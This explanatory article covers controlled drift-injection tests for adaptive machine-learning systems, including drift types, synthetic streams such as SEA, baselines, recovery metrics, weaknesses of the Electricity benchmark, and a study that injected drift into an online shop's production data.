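# Testing adaptive learning systems with deliberate changes in data, observations and reward before deployment

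## What a controlled change test is

A controlled change test is an experiment on a machine-learning system that keeps adapting while people use it. The tester changes the data, the sensor readings, the rules of the environment or the reward that guides the system's learning, at a known time and by a known amount, then records how far performance falls and whether it recovers. Developers run these tests before deployment because conditions in use seldom stay as they were during training. Change over time in the process that produces a system's data, observations or rewards is called non-stationarity.

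### Why a fixed test set is not enough

A model is usually judged by training it on part of the data and counting its errors on the rest. This assumes that the model has finished learning and that later inputs will resemble the held-out ones. An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes in use because it updates its weights, its internal statistics or the record of experience it acts on, so the first assumption fails. The second fails when the data are non-stationary, meaning that their distribution changes over time. A score of 92% in March applies only to the March version of the system and to March data, so evaluation has to be repeated as new data arrive. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, argue for this reason against testing such a model on one static split at a single stage of its training.

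The most common replacement is test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation. The tester tests the system on each new example before training it on that example and its correct answer, which produces a curve of performance over time. A tester can instead pause at intervals and use a regularly updated held-out set, but this may miss conditions that appear and disappear between pauses. These choices can affect the reported results. Haug and colleagues collected the accuracy that five papers had reported for the same standard algorithm, and on one dataset the figures ranged from 66.83% to 80.34%. They attributed the spread to different evaluation strategies and unspecified behaviour.

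### Weights, statistics and context

How a system adapts matters to the tester, who will later have to switch that mechanism off for comparison. The best-known mechanism is updating the weights, the numerical parameters set during training. An online learner keeps updating them after each example or small batch.

A model can also adapt without changing its weights. Many models rescale their inputs using stored figures, such as an average or a minimum and maximum, which may be updated as data arrives. Haug and colleagues recommend updating these figures incrementally because the scale of an input can shift, but they warn about outliers. If a reading normally lies between 0 and 50 and one faulty value of 1,000 becomes the new maximum, every normal reading falls in the bottom 5% of the range.

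The remaining way for a system to adapt is through its context. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys decision-making models whose weights stay fixed after training and whose input includes a record of past observations, actions and rewards. These models change their behaviour as new entries are added to the record. Their weakness is that old entries stay there after the environment has changed. A written summary of what worked last month may be worded just as confidently once it is wrong.

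### New inputs and new answers

A spam filter illustrates what can change. Let X be a message and Y the correct verdict on it, wanted or unwanted. The joint probability P(X, Y) describes the full mix of messages and correct verdicts the filter faces. It is the product of P(X), how often each kind of message arrives, and P(Y|X), how likely each verdict is to be correct for a given message.

Covariate shift, or virtual drift, is a change in P(X) alone. For example, offers from shops might rise from a tenth of the mail to half in December, while the owner of the inbox wants the same offers as before. Concept drift, or real drift, is a change in P(Y|X). If the owner buys a house and starts to want furniture advertisements that used to be a nuisance, the correct answers change even though the messages are the same.

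Covariate shift can still reduce accuracy, even though the correct answers haven't changed. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. Many inputs may fall in a region that was rare before, where the model had learned only a rough boundary between the classes, or they may fall in a new region. If the owner of the inbox moves to Lisbon, which of these problems the filter has with Portuguese mail depends on whether its training data contained a little Portuguese or none.

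The literature uses these terms less strictly. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in P(X, Y) and treats the two kinds above as separate sources of it. Cossu and colleagues recount several competing definitions of "virtual drift" and add that researchers on data streams have often seen little practical use for the distinction, since the model needs an update either way. The distinction matters to a tester because a system does damage by discarding old knowledge after a covariate shift, when that knowledge still holds, but by keeping it after concept drift, when it contradicts the new.

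### The agent loop

Some adaptive systems, called agents, act on the world as well as classifying it. At each step, an agent receives an observation, which is a partial and perhaps distorted view of the true state of its environment. It then chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. In a heating controller, the state is the true temperature of the building, the observation is a thermometer reading, the action is a boiler setting, and the reward might be comfort minus the cost of fuel.

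Run and Ding put a time index on every part of this loop, because every part can change. A tester can therefore intervene at several places.

| Point of intervention | In the heating example | Knowledge that goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The thermometer reads two degrees too high | What temperature a reading stands for |
| Dynamics (how actions alter the state) | A window stays open | How fast the room warms at a given setting |
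| Action | Someone reverses the boiler dial | What each command does |
| Reward | The price of fuel doubles | Which temperature is worth paying for |

The thermometer fault is an example of observation skew, a systematic difference between the true state and what the system receives. Random noise is different because averaging many readings removes most of it but leaves a fixed offset unchanged. A deliberate change in the reward is called a reward perturbation, and it can be concept drift in the strict sense. In an example from Cossu and colleagues, a robot earns ten points for touching a certain object and is later punished for the same touch.

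They also point out a complication specific to agents. As an agent learns, it acts differently and so meets different situations, which shifts its inputs even in an environment that never changes. A tester who sees an agent's data shift therefore needs a parallel run without the injected change to tell whether that change caused the shift.

### How the change unfolds

Researchers commonly sort changes into four types by how they unfold over time. In a sudden change, new conditions replace the old from one example to the next. In a gradual change, the old and new conditions alternate, with the new ones appearing more and more often. For example, the owner of the inbox, not yet sure about the house, welcomes furniture advertisements on some days and deletes them on others. An incremental change passes through stages that match neither the start nor the end, as when the owner's interest widens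 from sofas to lamps and then to garden chairs. A recurring change brings back earlier conditions, as with the December offers.

These profiles are not sharply separated. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) concluded that many of the established types of drift are subjective. A tester does better to state when the change begins, how many examples it takes to complete, and whether the old conditions return.

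How good a method looks can depend on the profile of the change. *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts in Data Streams* (Halstead, Koh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that keep a separate classifier for each set of conditions and reuse it when those conditions return. Methods were scored with κ, a measure of accuracy corrected for chance on which 1 is perfect. An earlier method, FiCSUM, searches its stored classifiers only after a detector raises an alarm. On one dataset it scored 0.93 when changes were abrupt and 0.76 when each was spread over a width of 2,500. A classifier with near-perfect knowledge of the conditions fell only from 0.95 to 0.90, so most of FiCSUM's loss came from the method and not from the harder stream.

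Recurrence tests memory. A system that uses only its most recent experience does well when old conditions never return and badly when they do, while the reverse is true of a system that keeps everything. Run and Ding therefore ask for at least one test in which the system should discard old experience and one in which it should use it again.

### Running the test

The test begins with a baseline period, in which the system runs under unaltered conditions until its performance is steady. The tester measures any later loss against that steady level.

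The change point is the moment at which the injected change begins. Testers need to record its exact position. Haug and colleagues observe that, without it, a dip in performance could come from the change, noisy data, an unstable model or chance. Real datasets rarely include this information, and Lu and colleagues name the missing start and end times of changes as a main limitation of public datasets. The record should also include the severity of the change, meaning its size in a stated unit.

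When the system is an agent, the tester also has to decide whether to announce the change and whether to keep the agent's record of past experience. If a clear message announces the new conditions, the test mostly measures whether the agent can follow an instruction. If the tester wipes the record when the change occurs, the test can't show whether stale entries would have misled the agent. For Run and Ding, the central case is the hard one, where the change is hidden and the record holds both old and new evidence.

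During the observation period, the tester logs performance at every step, for long enough to see it level off. The tester needs the correct answers throughout. In ordinary use, these may arrive late. A bank, for example, may not recognise a fraudulent payment for days or weeks. To test how the system copes with that delay, the tester can withhold the answers from the system for a while and still score it immediately.

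A curve alone does not show whether adaptation helped, so the tester also runs two baselines on the same stream in the same order. The frozen baseline is the same system with adaptation switched off at the change point. Depending on how the system adapts, this stops updates to its weights, updates to its stored statistics, or new entries in its record. If the adapting system performs worse than its frozen baseline, it has collapsed. The oracle baseline is a system trained for the new conditions or told about them, and it shows the best performance one could expect after the change.

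Halstead and colleagues used a pair of this kind. Their lower bound was a non-adaptive Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive. Their upper bound was an oracle that always picked the right stored classifier, but only 100 observations after each change. An oracle can have a delay, but the delay should be stated. On some of their datasets the two bounds were close, so even perfect adaptation would have gained little. When they made the underlying rules more complex, the advantage of their method, SELeCT, was clearest where the gap between the bounds was wide. A small benefit from adaptation may therefore be due to the task rather than the method.

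Finally, the tester repeats the whole run with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the order of the data and anything else left to chance. Halstead and colleagues averaged their main results over 45 seeds. On a stream whose rules came from random decision trees, FiCSUM averaged a κ of 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a single run could easily have produced 0.26 or 0.48.

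### Measuring the damage and the recovery

The initial drop is the difference between average performance just before the change point and just after it. Haug and colleagues compute both averages over windows of the same length. A short window captures performance at its worst, while a long one includes some of the recovery.

Recovery time is the number of steps or examples from the change point until performance returns to a stated level. Haug and colleagues use the average performance before the change as that level. The system may never reach it if the new task is harder, and if each step scores a single example as right or wrong, the first right answer after the change satisfies their formula. Run and Ding avoid both problems by averaging over a sliding window and measuring when the system reaches a chosen fraction of the oracle's performance in that window. According to the summary in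 *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021), Shaker and Hüllermeier measure from when performance falls below 95% of its level on the old conditions until it rises above 95% of its level on the new ones. Recovery times from different papers are comparable only if these details match.

Some systems contain a detector that raises an alarm when it registers a change. The tester also records this detector's detection delay, the number of steps from the change point to the first alarm, and its false alarms, which are alarms raised when nothing has changed. Neither figure means much alone, because a detector can catch every change by firing at every step or avoid false alarms by never firing. Detecting a change also does not guarantee good performance, since Halstead and colleagues found that choosing the right stored classifier more often did not always raise accuracy by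 much.

Dynamic regret puts the whole episode into one number. If bₜ is the value of the best policy for the conditions at step t, and aₜ the value of what the system actually did, then over n steps

dynamic regret = (b₁ − a₁) + (b₂ − a₂) + … + (bₙ − aₙ).

Dynamic regret is called "dynamic" because the best policy, against which the system is compared, can change whenever conditions do. For a classifier, it is roughly the number of errors the system makes beyond those the best policy makes. It includes the loss from every step on which the system lags, but two systems with the same regret can have quite different performance curves, one with a short, deep drop and the other with a long, shallow one.

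### An invented example

Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 92% during the baseline period. The tester then injects a sudden concept drift and measures accuracy over the next 2,000 examples. The frozen baseline drops to 70% and stays there. The oracle scores 90%. The adaptive system falls to 65%, lower than the frozen one because its first updates reduce its accuracy, and then rises linearly to 88%.

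The adaptive system's accuracy over the period averages 76.5%, halfway between 65% and 88%, so it makes 470 errors. The frozen baseline makes 600, and the oracle, which has perfect knowledge of the new conditions, makes 200. Adaptation therefore avoids 130 errors, about a third of the 400 the oracle avoids. The system still makes 270 more errors than the oracle, which is its dynamic regret.

The other measures depend on the tester's choices. The initial drop is 26 points when measured over a window of 200 examples and 15.5 points over a window of 2,000. The system takes about 1,390 examples to recover to 90% of the oracle's accuracy and about 1,780 to recover to 95% of it. If recovery means returning to the old 92%, neither the system nor the oracle ever recovers.

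The length of the observation period matters just as much. The adaptive system performs worst of the three until about example 435 and does not make up for its early errors until about example 870. A test that stopped after 500 examples would have counted roughly 161 errors for the adaptive system and 150 for the frozen baseline, so its result would have been that adaptation does harm. That result would be correct for a product whose conditions change every 800 examples, if the error figures were the same after each change.

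## Artificial data streams with a known change point

Recorded datasets rarely have known change points, so researchers often generate the data instead. A short program produces random inputs, labels them with a rule, and switches to another rule after a number of examples the tester chooses. In 2022, Haug and colleagues observed that such streams still dominated the research literature.

### Moving a threshold

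The standard artificial stream is called SEA, after the learning method in Street and Kim (2001), *A streaming ensemble algorithm (SEA) for large-scale classification*. Each example consists of three numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 10. The label depends only on whether the sum of the first two, x₁ + x₂, is above or below a threshold, so the third number is irrelevant.

The tester injects a change by moving the threshold. This changes some of the correct answers but not the distribution of the inputs, so it is concept drift in the strict sense. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, point out that a method that monitors only the inputs cannot detect such a change.

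The severity follows from simple geometry. The pairs (x₁, x₂) fill a square with an area of 100. Those below a threshold θ of 10 or less fill a triangle in one corner with an area of θ²/2, so they make up θ²/200 of all examples. When the threshold moves from 8 to 9, the examples between the two lines change their label:

share of labels changed = (81 − 64)/200 = 8.5%.

A move from 9 to 7 changes (81 − 49)/200 = 16% of labels. A frozen baseline that had learned the old rule perfectly would lose the same share in accuracy, exactly 8.5 points when the threshold moves from 8 to 9 and 16 when it moves from 9 to 7. An imperfect one loses less, because some of its old mistakes between the two threshold lines become correct answers. The distance the threshold moves is a poorer measure of severity, since a step from 7 to 8 changes 7.5% of labels and a step from 8 to 9 changes 8.5%.

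STAGGER, a generator from 1986, produces objects with a size, a colour and a shape. Each attribute has three possible values, which makes 27 different objects, and a logical rule determines their labels. Changing the rule from "small and red" to "green or round" reverses the labels of 16 of the 27. If all objects are equally common, the severity is 59%, about seven times that of SEA's step from 8 to 9.

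The rotating hyperplane changes gradually, whereas SEA and STAGGER normally change abruptly. Its examples have several numerical inputs, ten in a common version, and each example's label depends on which side of a flat boundary it falls. The generator keeps adjusting the boundary's weights, so the boundary slowly turns. If the examples are spread evenly in all directions around a point on the boundary, a turn of 18 degrees relabels 10% of them (18/180).

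The error rate can fall while such a change is still going on, so a drop doesn't show that the change has ended. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) includes an example in which the boundary rotates throughout, yet the error rate falls because the learner's estimate catches up with it.

### Blending the old rule with the new

Testers can also spread a switch between two rules over time. MOA, short for Massive Online Analysis, is free software for experiments on data streams. MOA's *Tutorial 5* describes two main settings, the position of the change, which is its centre, and its width, which is the length of the window in which it takes place. For each example, the program picks the old or the new generator at random, and the odds shift along an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. In the Python version, scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.data.ConceptDriftStream*,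 the probability that example t comes from the new generator is

f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−4(t − p)/w)),

where p is the position and w the width. At the position itself the probability is 50%. Half a width earlier it is already 12%, and half a width later it is 88%. It reaches 2% and 98% only a full width to either side. In practice, then, the transition lasts about twice as long as the setting suggests.

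CapyMOA's *Simulating Concept Drifts with the DriftStream API*, a guide to the current Python interface, builds a stream from three SEA rules. The first change is at example 5,000 with a width of 1,000, and the second is at example 10,000 with a width of 2,000. In MOA's numbering, these rules have thresholds of 8, 9 and 7, so the severities are 8.5% and 16%. The second change is almost twice as large but takes twice as long, so at their midpoints both relabel examples at nearly the same rate. A system that adapts quickly might never fall far behind during either change.

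Testers can easily mistake the position setting for the change point. Around example 4,700 of this stream, 23% of examples already follow the second rule. A tester who counts every alarm before 5,000 as false will therefore penalise a detector that correctly raises an alarm there. Example 4,000 is a better choice of change point. Similarly, conditions are stable only from about 6,000 to 8,000, which leaves 2,000 examples to observe a full recovery.

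CapyMOA treats a width of 0 or 1 as an abrupt change, and its *drift* module can replace the sigmoid with a straight-line ramp. Either curve produces a gradual change, in which a point with a sum of 8.5 may have the old label at one moment and the new one at the next. For an incremental change, the tester has to move the threshold to 8.1, then 8.2 and so on.

### Whether accuracy reflects detection

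A tester who knows the change point can score a detector's alarms directly against it. Many papers instead report only the accuracy of the classifier that the detector controls, assuming that better detection improves accuracy. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) tested this assumption on streams from seven generators, including SEA and the hyperplane.

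Instead of comparing real detectors, Komorniczak used an artificial one that raises alarms at random with a set probability, which produces detection records of widely varying quality. In the main accuracy experiment, each stream contained 500 chunks of 200 examples and between 3 and 25 sudden changes. A classifier learned from the first chunk and stayed fixed until an alarm, when a new one replaced it. Komorniczak ran 50 streams for each of ten settings and compared accuracy with eight measures of detection, including the share of changes missed, the delay, the rate of false alarms and the average distance from an alarm to the nearest change.

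Accuracy was most closely related to missed changes, and was higher when the detector missed fewer of them. Its relationships with the other measures of detection were weaker, and some were the opposite of what would be expected, with accuracy higher when the detector raised more false alarms and when its alarms were further from any real change. This held for all five types of classifier tested.

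The study's design probably accounts for part of this result. A missed change leaves an outdated model in place until the next alarm. A false alarm does little harm, because the old classifier had learned from only 200 examples and its replacement presumably learns from as many. A model trained on 50,000 examples would lose much more if it were rebuilt needlessly. Komorniczak also tied the alarm rate to the number of changes in the stream, so the study doesn't cover detectors that raise alarms constantly or hardly ever.

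The relationship between accuracy and detection also depended on the generator. It was clear for the hyperplane and three other generators but weak for SEA and two more. A likely reason in SEA's case is the low severity of some of its changes. Switching between any two of its usual thresholds (7, 8, 9 and 9.5) changes between 4.6% and 20.6% of labels. Missing one of the smaller changes lowers accuracy so little that a poor detector can look as good as an excellent one.

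A system can adapt without a detector. Komorniczak cites a 2017 study by Albert Bifet in which rebuilding the classifier each time a fixed number of examples had arrived gave better accuracy than all the detectors he evaluated. Suppose that SEA's threshold moves abruptly from 9 to 7 and that a system rebuilds every 500 examples. On average, the change comes halfway through an interval, so the outdated model stays in use for 250 examples and makes about 40 extra errors. Using a detector that needs 300 examples to confirm the same change results in 48. The fixed schedule leads to fewer errors without any information about when the rule changed, although it uses more computation and labelled data.

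### High scores on the Electricity data

The same problem had already affected research on recorded data. The Electricity dataset contains 45,312 half-hourly readings from the market in New South Wales, Australia, between May 1996 and December 1998. The task is to predict whether the price will go up or down. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) counted more than 40 drift experiments that used the dataset. In one of them, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012), adding a detector significantly improved both classifiers tested. The results did not show whether the detector's alarms marked abrupt changes or the accumulation of slow ones.

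Žliobaitė considered a system that cannot detect change. It ignores the inputs and predicts whichever label has been most common since its last restart. After each example, it restarts with a fixed probability. If that probability is zero, the system always predicts a fall and is right 58% of the time. If the probability is one, it always repeats the latest label and is right 85% of the time. Between these extremes, accuracy rises as random restarts become more frequent.

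This happens because the price tends to keep moving in the same direction. If successive labels were independent, repeating the last one would be right 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). In the actual data, the direction reverses only about once in seven readings. Each random restart shortens the system's memory, and a short memory works well on long runs of the same label. Žliobaitė tested ten adaptive classifiers in MOA, and only two beat the 85.3% accuracy of repeating the last label.

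Souza and colleagues found the same weakness in two other popular datasets. On Forest Covertype, a dataset about types of woodland, repeating the last label scored 95%, while a classifier with a drift detector scored 88%. On Poker-hand, the scores were 75% and 62%. Poker hands from a shuffled deck cannot drift. The version on MOA's website lists the hands in a different order from the original dataset, and repeating the last label scores only 43% in the original order.

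SEA does not have this flaw, because its examples are independent. With a threshold of 8, repeating the last label is right 56% of the time, compared with 68% for always predicting the more common label.

Recent papers still use Electricity. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) describes it as a widely recognised benchmark for drift detection and reports an error rate that settles around 0.146, without the abrupt jumps in an earlier study. The paper suggests that the model's ability to adapt may explain the difference. But that error rate is equivalent to an accuracy of 85.4%, almost exactly the score for repeating the last label. *AIBL* (2026) is more cautious and reports no recovery times on Electricity, because the dataset has no marked change points. It evaluates each method only on its successive predictions.

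### Comparing generated and recorded streams

In *OEBench*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined whether conclusions from generated streams hold for recorded ones. They grouped 55 recorded streams by similarity, chose five representative ones, and compared ten learning methods on those five. They also ran several methods on six generated streams, including SEA, STAGGER and the hyperplane. Boosted trees are sets of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They performed well on the generated streams, either alone or in an ensemble, but no single method was consistently best on the recorded streams. Diao and colleagues concluded that results from the generated streams gave a heavily biased picture.

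| Recorded stream | Task | Error of boosted trees | Lowest error of any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | Choose a class | 0.181 | 0.136 |
| Electricity | Choose a class | 0.256 | 0.250 |
| Insects | Choose a class | 0.306 | 0.269 |
| Air quality in Beijing | Predict a number | 0.498 | 0.166 |
| Power use in Tetouan | Predict a number | 0.800 | 0.779 |

The gap is by far the largest on the air quality stream, and drift may not be the cause. That stream has many missing values and requires the system to predict a number, while none of the six generated streams has either feature. On Electricity, boosted trees come very close to the best result. The comparison is good evidence that a ranking of methods on SEA doesn't carry over to a different kind of task, but weaker evidence that the artificial changes were unrealistic.

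Diao and colleagues also reported that the generated streams contained relatively little drift. The true change points in recorded streams are unknown, so they estimated the amount of drift with a set of detectors and checked this estimate on SEA. The average score correctly increased with the number of successive rules, from 0.000114 with 4 rules to 0.000229 with 8 and 0.000263 with 16. However, the last doubling raised the score by only 15%, so the estimate may understate drift in streams that change often.

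Their shuffling experiment is easier to interpret. They put the examples of the room and air-quality streams in random order, which removes any drift but keeps the same data. Error then fell steadily, without the spikes that had appeared in the original order. Something about the original sequence was therefore causing the spikes, though the experiment doesn't show when the individual changes happened.

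The selection of recorded datasets can also be biased. Souza and colleagues compared two drift detectors, DDM and CUSUM, on different groups of three recorded datasets. DDM performed better on one group, CUSUM performed better on another, and the two were about equal on a third.

A more recent approach is to inject changes into recorded data. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) uses eight recorded streams and some with injected changes. It includes Poker-hand as a control on which the system should never return to an earlier model. If a preliminary filter catches an injected change that is meant to be subtle, or misses one that is meant to be obvious, the experimenters adjust the stream before comparing any responses. This prevents them from tuning the stream to favour one response, but it means that "subtle" is defined relative to that filter.

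### Mosquitoes at known temperatures

Souza and colleagues created the Insects datasets as a compromise between generated and recorded data. They were developing a trap that identifies flying insects from the flicker of an infrared beam as their wings cross it. Temperature affects how fast the wings beat, so a warm day changes the signal of every species. They kept insects in chambers, varied the temperature between 20 and 40 °C, and recorded around a million flights over about three months. Most of the datasets use three species of mosquito, with males and females as separate classes.

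They then arranged the recordings by temperature and removed the temperature from the data. In the smaller of two streams with abrupt changes, the first insects fly at 30 °C and the next at 20 °C, and the temperature then jumps four more times. The signals and the effect of heat on them are real, but the researchers decided when each change occurs, so all five change points are known.

Separate classifiers for each of six temperatures averaged 90% accuracy, against 84% for one classifier covering all six. At 24 °C the difference was 20 percentage points. The separate classifiers are an oracle baseline because they depend on knowing the temperature. The same wingbeat can indicate one species on a cool day and another on a warm one, so a change of temperature causes concept drift as well as covariate shift.

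The known change points made it possible to compare drift detectors directly on the smaller abrupt stream. Each detector controlled the same simple classifier, which scored 50.8% without a detector.

| Detector | Alarms (true changes: 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 5 | 60.4% |
| ADWIN | 7 | 62.5% |
| STEPD | 28 | 66.0% |
| EWMA | 90 | 65.4% |

DDM, which monitors the overall error rate for a significant rise, raised exactly the right number of alarms but had the lowest accuracy of the seven detectors in the full comparison. STEPD, which compares recent accuracy with overall accuracy, had the highest. It found all five changes but also raised 23 other alarms, most of which brought no improvement. These results, from real detectors and real signals, agree with Komorniczak's finding. But more alarms do not always help. On the larger abrupt stream, where the classes are unequal in size,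 EWMA raised 85 alarms but barely improved on the classifier's accuracy without a detector.

Souza and colleagues' result on a stream they produced in random order is harder to explain. By their reasoning, this stream must be free of drift, yet ADWIN raised 237 alarms on it and increased accuracy from 46.0% to 49.9%. If the stream has no drift, all of those alarms were false and the restarts helped for some other reason. The paper is inconsistent about whether the stream drifts, since its list of change points describes it as changing throughout.

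Souza and colleagues acknowledge that critics could call their data "semi-real", because they rearranged the recordings and shuffled similar examples. The datasets also have no timestamps, so they can't show whether a system updates fast enough to keep up with arriving insects. Later users have sometimes overlooked the rearrangement. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* prefers the versions with unequal classes on the grounds that they preserve the sensor's natural order and mix of insects. But Souza and colleagues ordered both versions by temperature and varied the mix of classes themselves to imitate influences such as the time of day and predators.

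## Drift injected into an online shop's production data

Trendyol, a Turkish online shop, has a table of about 137.5 million rows that feeds its live recommendation system. Each row describes a collection of products and how closely it resembles a particular item, called its seed. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) injected concept drift into this table and recorded which statistical tests raised an alarm. As with the Insects data, the inputs are real and the researchers know where the change begins, but here they had to invent the correct answers.

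### An artificial label

To inject concept drift, a tester needs a column of correct answers, or labels, to change, but the table had no usable one. Of its 158 single-number columns, 148 contained zero in every row, including those for clicks, users and shopping carts. Pullu and colleagues therefore made labels from two columns that did vary.

Under the old rule, a row's label is 1 if the collection has any visual similarity to its seed, which is true of 22% of rows. Under the new rule, the label is 1 if there is any similarity in the text, which is true of 45%. The switch imitates a ranking system that moves from pictures to descriptions. The two rules disagree on 57.24% of rows, so a complete switch would change about 40% of all labels from 0 to 1 and about 17% from 1 to 0.

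Three settings control how much of the switch takes effect. The blend weight, α, rises from 0 before the change to 1 when it is complete. The scope is the share of rows exposed to the change. The severity, σ, is how strongly an exposed row follows the new rule, so the word has a narrower meaning here than the size of the whole change. If a is a row's label under the old rule and b its label under the new one, the chance that an exposed row receives a 1 is

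p = a + α × σ × (b − a).

A row outside the scope keeps its old label.

For example, an exposed row with no visual similarity but some similarity in the text has a = 0 and b = 1. If the severity is 0.75 and the row lies halfway through the change, where α is 0.5, then p = 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.375. If the row lies after the change is complete, p = 0.75. The program converts the row's identifier into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as a random draw, and assigns a 1 if that number is below p. A row whose number is 0.6 would keep its 0 at the halfway point but receive a 1 after the change is complete.

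Labels never change on rows where the rules agree, because b − a is zero. Where the change is complete, the expected share of changed labels is therefore severity × scope × 0.5724. This is 25.8% in the strong regime (severity 0.75, scope 0.60) and 1.4% in the weak regime (severity 0.25, scope 0.10).

### Eight scenarios

Pullu and colleagues combined the two regimes with four types of drift. Sudden drift takes full effect 60% of the way through the table. Gradual and incremental drift begin at the same point but take roughly another 15% of the rows to complete. No intermediate rule applies, so the "incremental" version is gradual drift with a straight-line ramp instead of a sigmoid. Recurring drift switches on and off in blocks.

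The researchers describe the weak regime as changing 0.29% to 0.57% of labels and the strong one as changing 5.2% to 10.3%. These are averages over the whole table, including the 60% of rows before the change. A weak drift in full effect changes 1.4% of labels.

The researchers sorted the rows by a hash, a scrambled form of the identifier, and cut the result into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows each. Because the rows are not in order of time, the experiment measures how well a test distinguishes one batch from another, but it can't show how many days a real change would go unnoticed.

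### Five ways to compare two samples

Each test compares a bucket with a fixed reference sample that contains no injected drift. Statisticians call this the two-sample problem.

The tests at Trendyol covered eleven columns: three identifiers, the size of the collection, six measures of similarity and the artificial label. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the reference sample with the bucket one column at a time and finds the largest gap between their cumulative shares. If 60% of the reference values but 40% of the bucket's values lie below some number, the gap there is 0.20. The test raises an alarm if the gap in any column exceeds a limit, which is made stricter because eleven columns are tested. A variant applies the same test to random weighted sums of the columns. The sliced Wasserstein distance also uses random weighted sums, but measures how far the values of one sample would have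 to move to match the other.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples using the smooth function whose average differs most between them. With a suitable family of functions, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. An exact calculation compares every row with every other, so doubling the rows quadruples the work, and the researchers ran it on only 3,000 rows at a time. Random Fourier features approximate MMD with less computation. The program passes each row through 200 random waves, averages each wave over each sample, and adds up the squared differences between the averages. The work then grows only in proportion to the number of rows. A full bucket took under 3 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for exact MMD on 3,000 rows.

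Averaged over all eight scenarios, the results were as follows.

| Test | Alarms in drifted buckets | Alarms in undrifted buckets | Correlation with injected drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, column by column | 100% | 100% | −0.09 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on random sums | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| Exact MMD | 100% | 98.4% | −0.02 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 48.2% | 10.0% | 0.42 |
| MMD with random Fourier features | 40.2% | 3.2% | 0.43 |

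These averages combine regimes with very different results. In the strong regime, MMD with random Fourier features raised an alarm in 80.4% of drifted buckets and 3.2% of undrifted ones, and its score correlated at 0.940 with the magnitude of the injected drift. The sliced Wasserstein distance detected 82.7% of drifted buckets but raised about three times as many false alarms.

Most of the misses probably came from buckets that had only partly changed. After a sudden drift, MMD with random Fourier features missed one of 21 drifted buckets, presumably the one containing the change point, where only about 9% of rows come after the change. It missed six of 21 when the drift was gradual or incremental, probably early in the transition. Each scenario ran only once, so the detection rates are rough. Detecting 15 of 21 buckets is consistent with a true rate from 50% to 86%.

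The comparison also favours the winning test. Pullu and colleagues set its alarm threshold using undrifted buckets from this same table, but left the other tests at their default limits. The column-by-column and exact MMD tests also ran on far fewer rows. The correlations are fairer than the alarm rates because they don't depend on a threshold, but the difference in sample size still affects them.

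### Alarms caused by identifiers

The column-by-column test failed because it uses the largest gap in any column, and that gap always came from one of two identifier columns, which had about 5.9 million and about 183,000 distinct values. The researchers compared the first 20,000 rows of each bucket with the first 10,000 rows of the reference table, and the gap for the identifiers was about 0.20 with or without drift. The gap for the label was only about 0.06. It would be only 0.10 even in a fully drifted bucket of the strong regime, because the gap for a yes-or-no column is the difference in the share of 1s.

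Pullu and colleagues haven't established whether the number of distinct values or the unequal sampling is the cause. Drawing both samples in the same way, and separately removing the identifiers, would show which. The researchers kept the identifiers because production tables normally contain such columns.

Testing columns separately also misses changes in the relationship between two columns when each keeps its own distribution, and no change to the sampling would fix this. The study also used generated streams, including SEA and STAGGER. On two other families of generated streams, the column-by-column test detected none of the rule changes, while the projection and kernel tests detected all of them.

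### Checking the injection

A tester who injects drift into a production table needs to know that an alarm came from the injection and not from a fault in the data. The scan for constant columns was the first safeguard, since a column that is always zero can't show a meaningful change. The column-by-column test had already failed when Pullu and colleagues recommended also screening for identifiers, missing values and mismatched samples.

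Once they had injected the drift, they ran four checks:

- They compared the share of changed labels with the share the formula predicts, and flagged any scenario that was off by more than 5% of the prediction.
- They confirmed that every label before the change point still followed the old rule.
- They compared the mean, spread and number of distinct values of each input column before and after the change, and flagged differences above 2%.
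- They confirmed that the expected and actual numbers of changed labels agreed in each bucket.

The check on early labels found no changed labels in bucket 25, which comes before the change point, yet the bucket's MMD score was about 20 times the average for undrifted buckets in every scenario. Its rows did differ from the reference data, with collections 19% larger and similarity scores 11% to 13% lower. The alarm therefore reflected a real difference in the data, but it counts as false because the injection didn't cause that difference. It probably accounts for the entire false alarm rate of 3.2%, which amounts to one bucket per scenario.

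The cause of the anomaly is unclear. The paper's main text attributes it to daytime traffic patterns, while an appendix suggests a batch of collections added together or a product category. The traffic explanation is hard to reconcile with the rows being sorted by a hash.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) avoids such anomalies by shuffling seven real datasets before injecting any change. It also repeats the injection at random points, which estimates chance variation better than a single run does. But shuffling removes seasonal patterns and other natural variation that a monitoring system must handle in use, so a test that performs well on shuffled data might still raise an alarm at every unusual batch.

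### The detection floor

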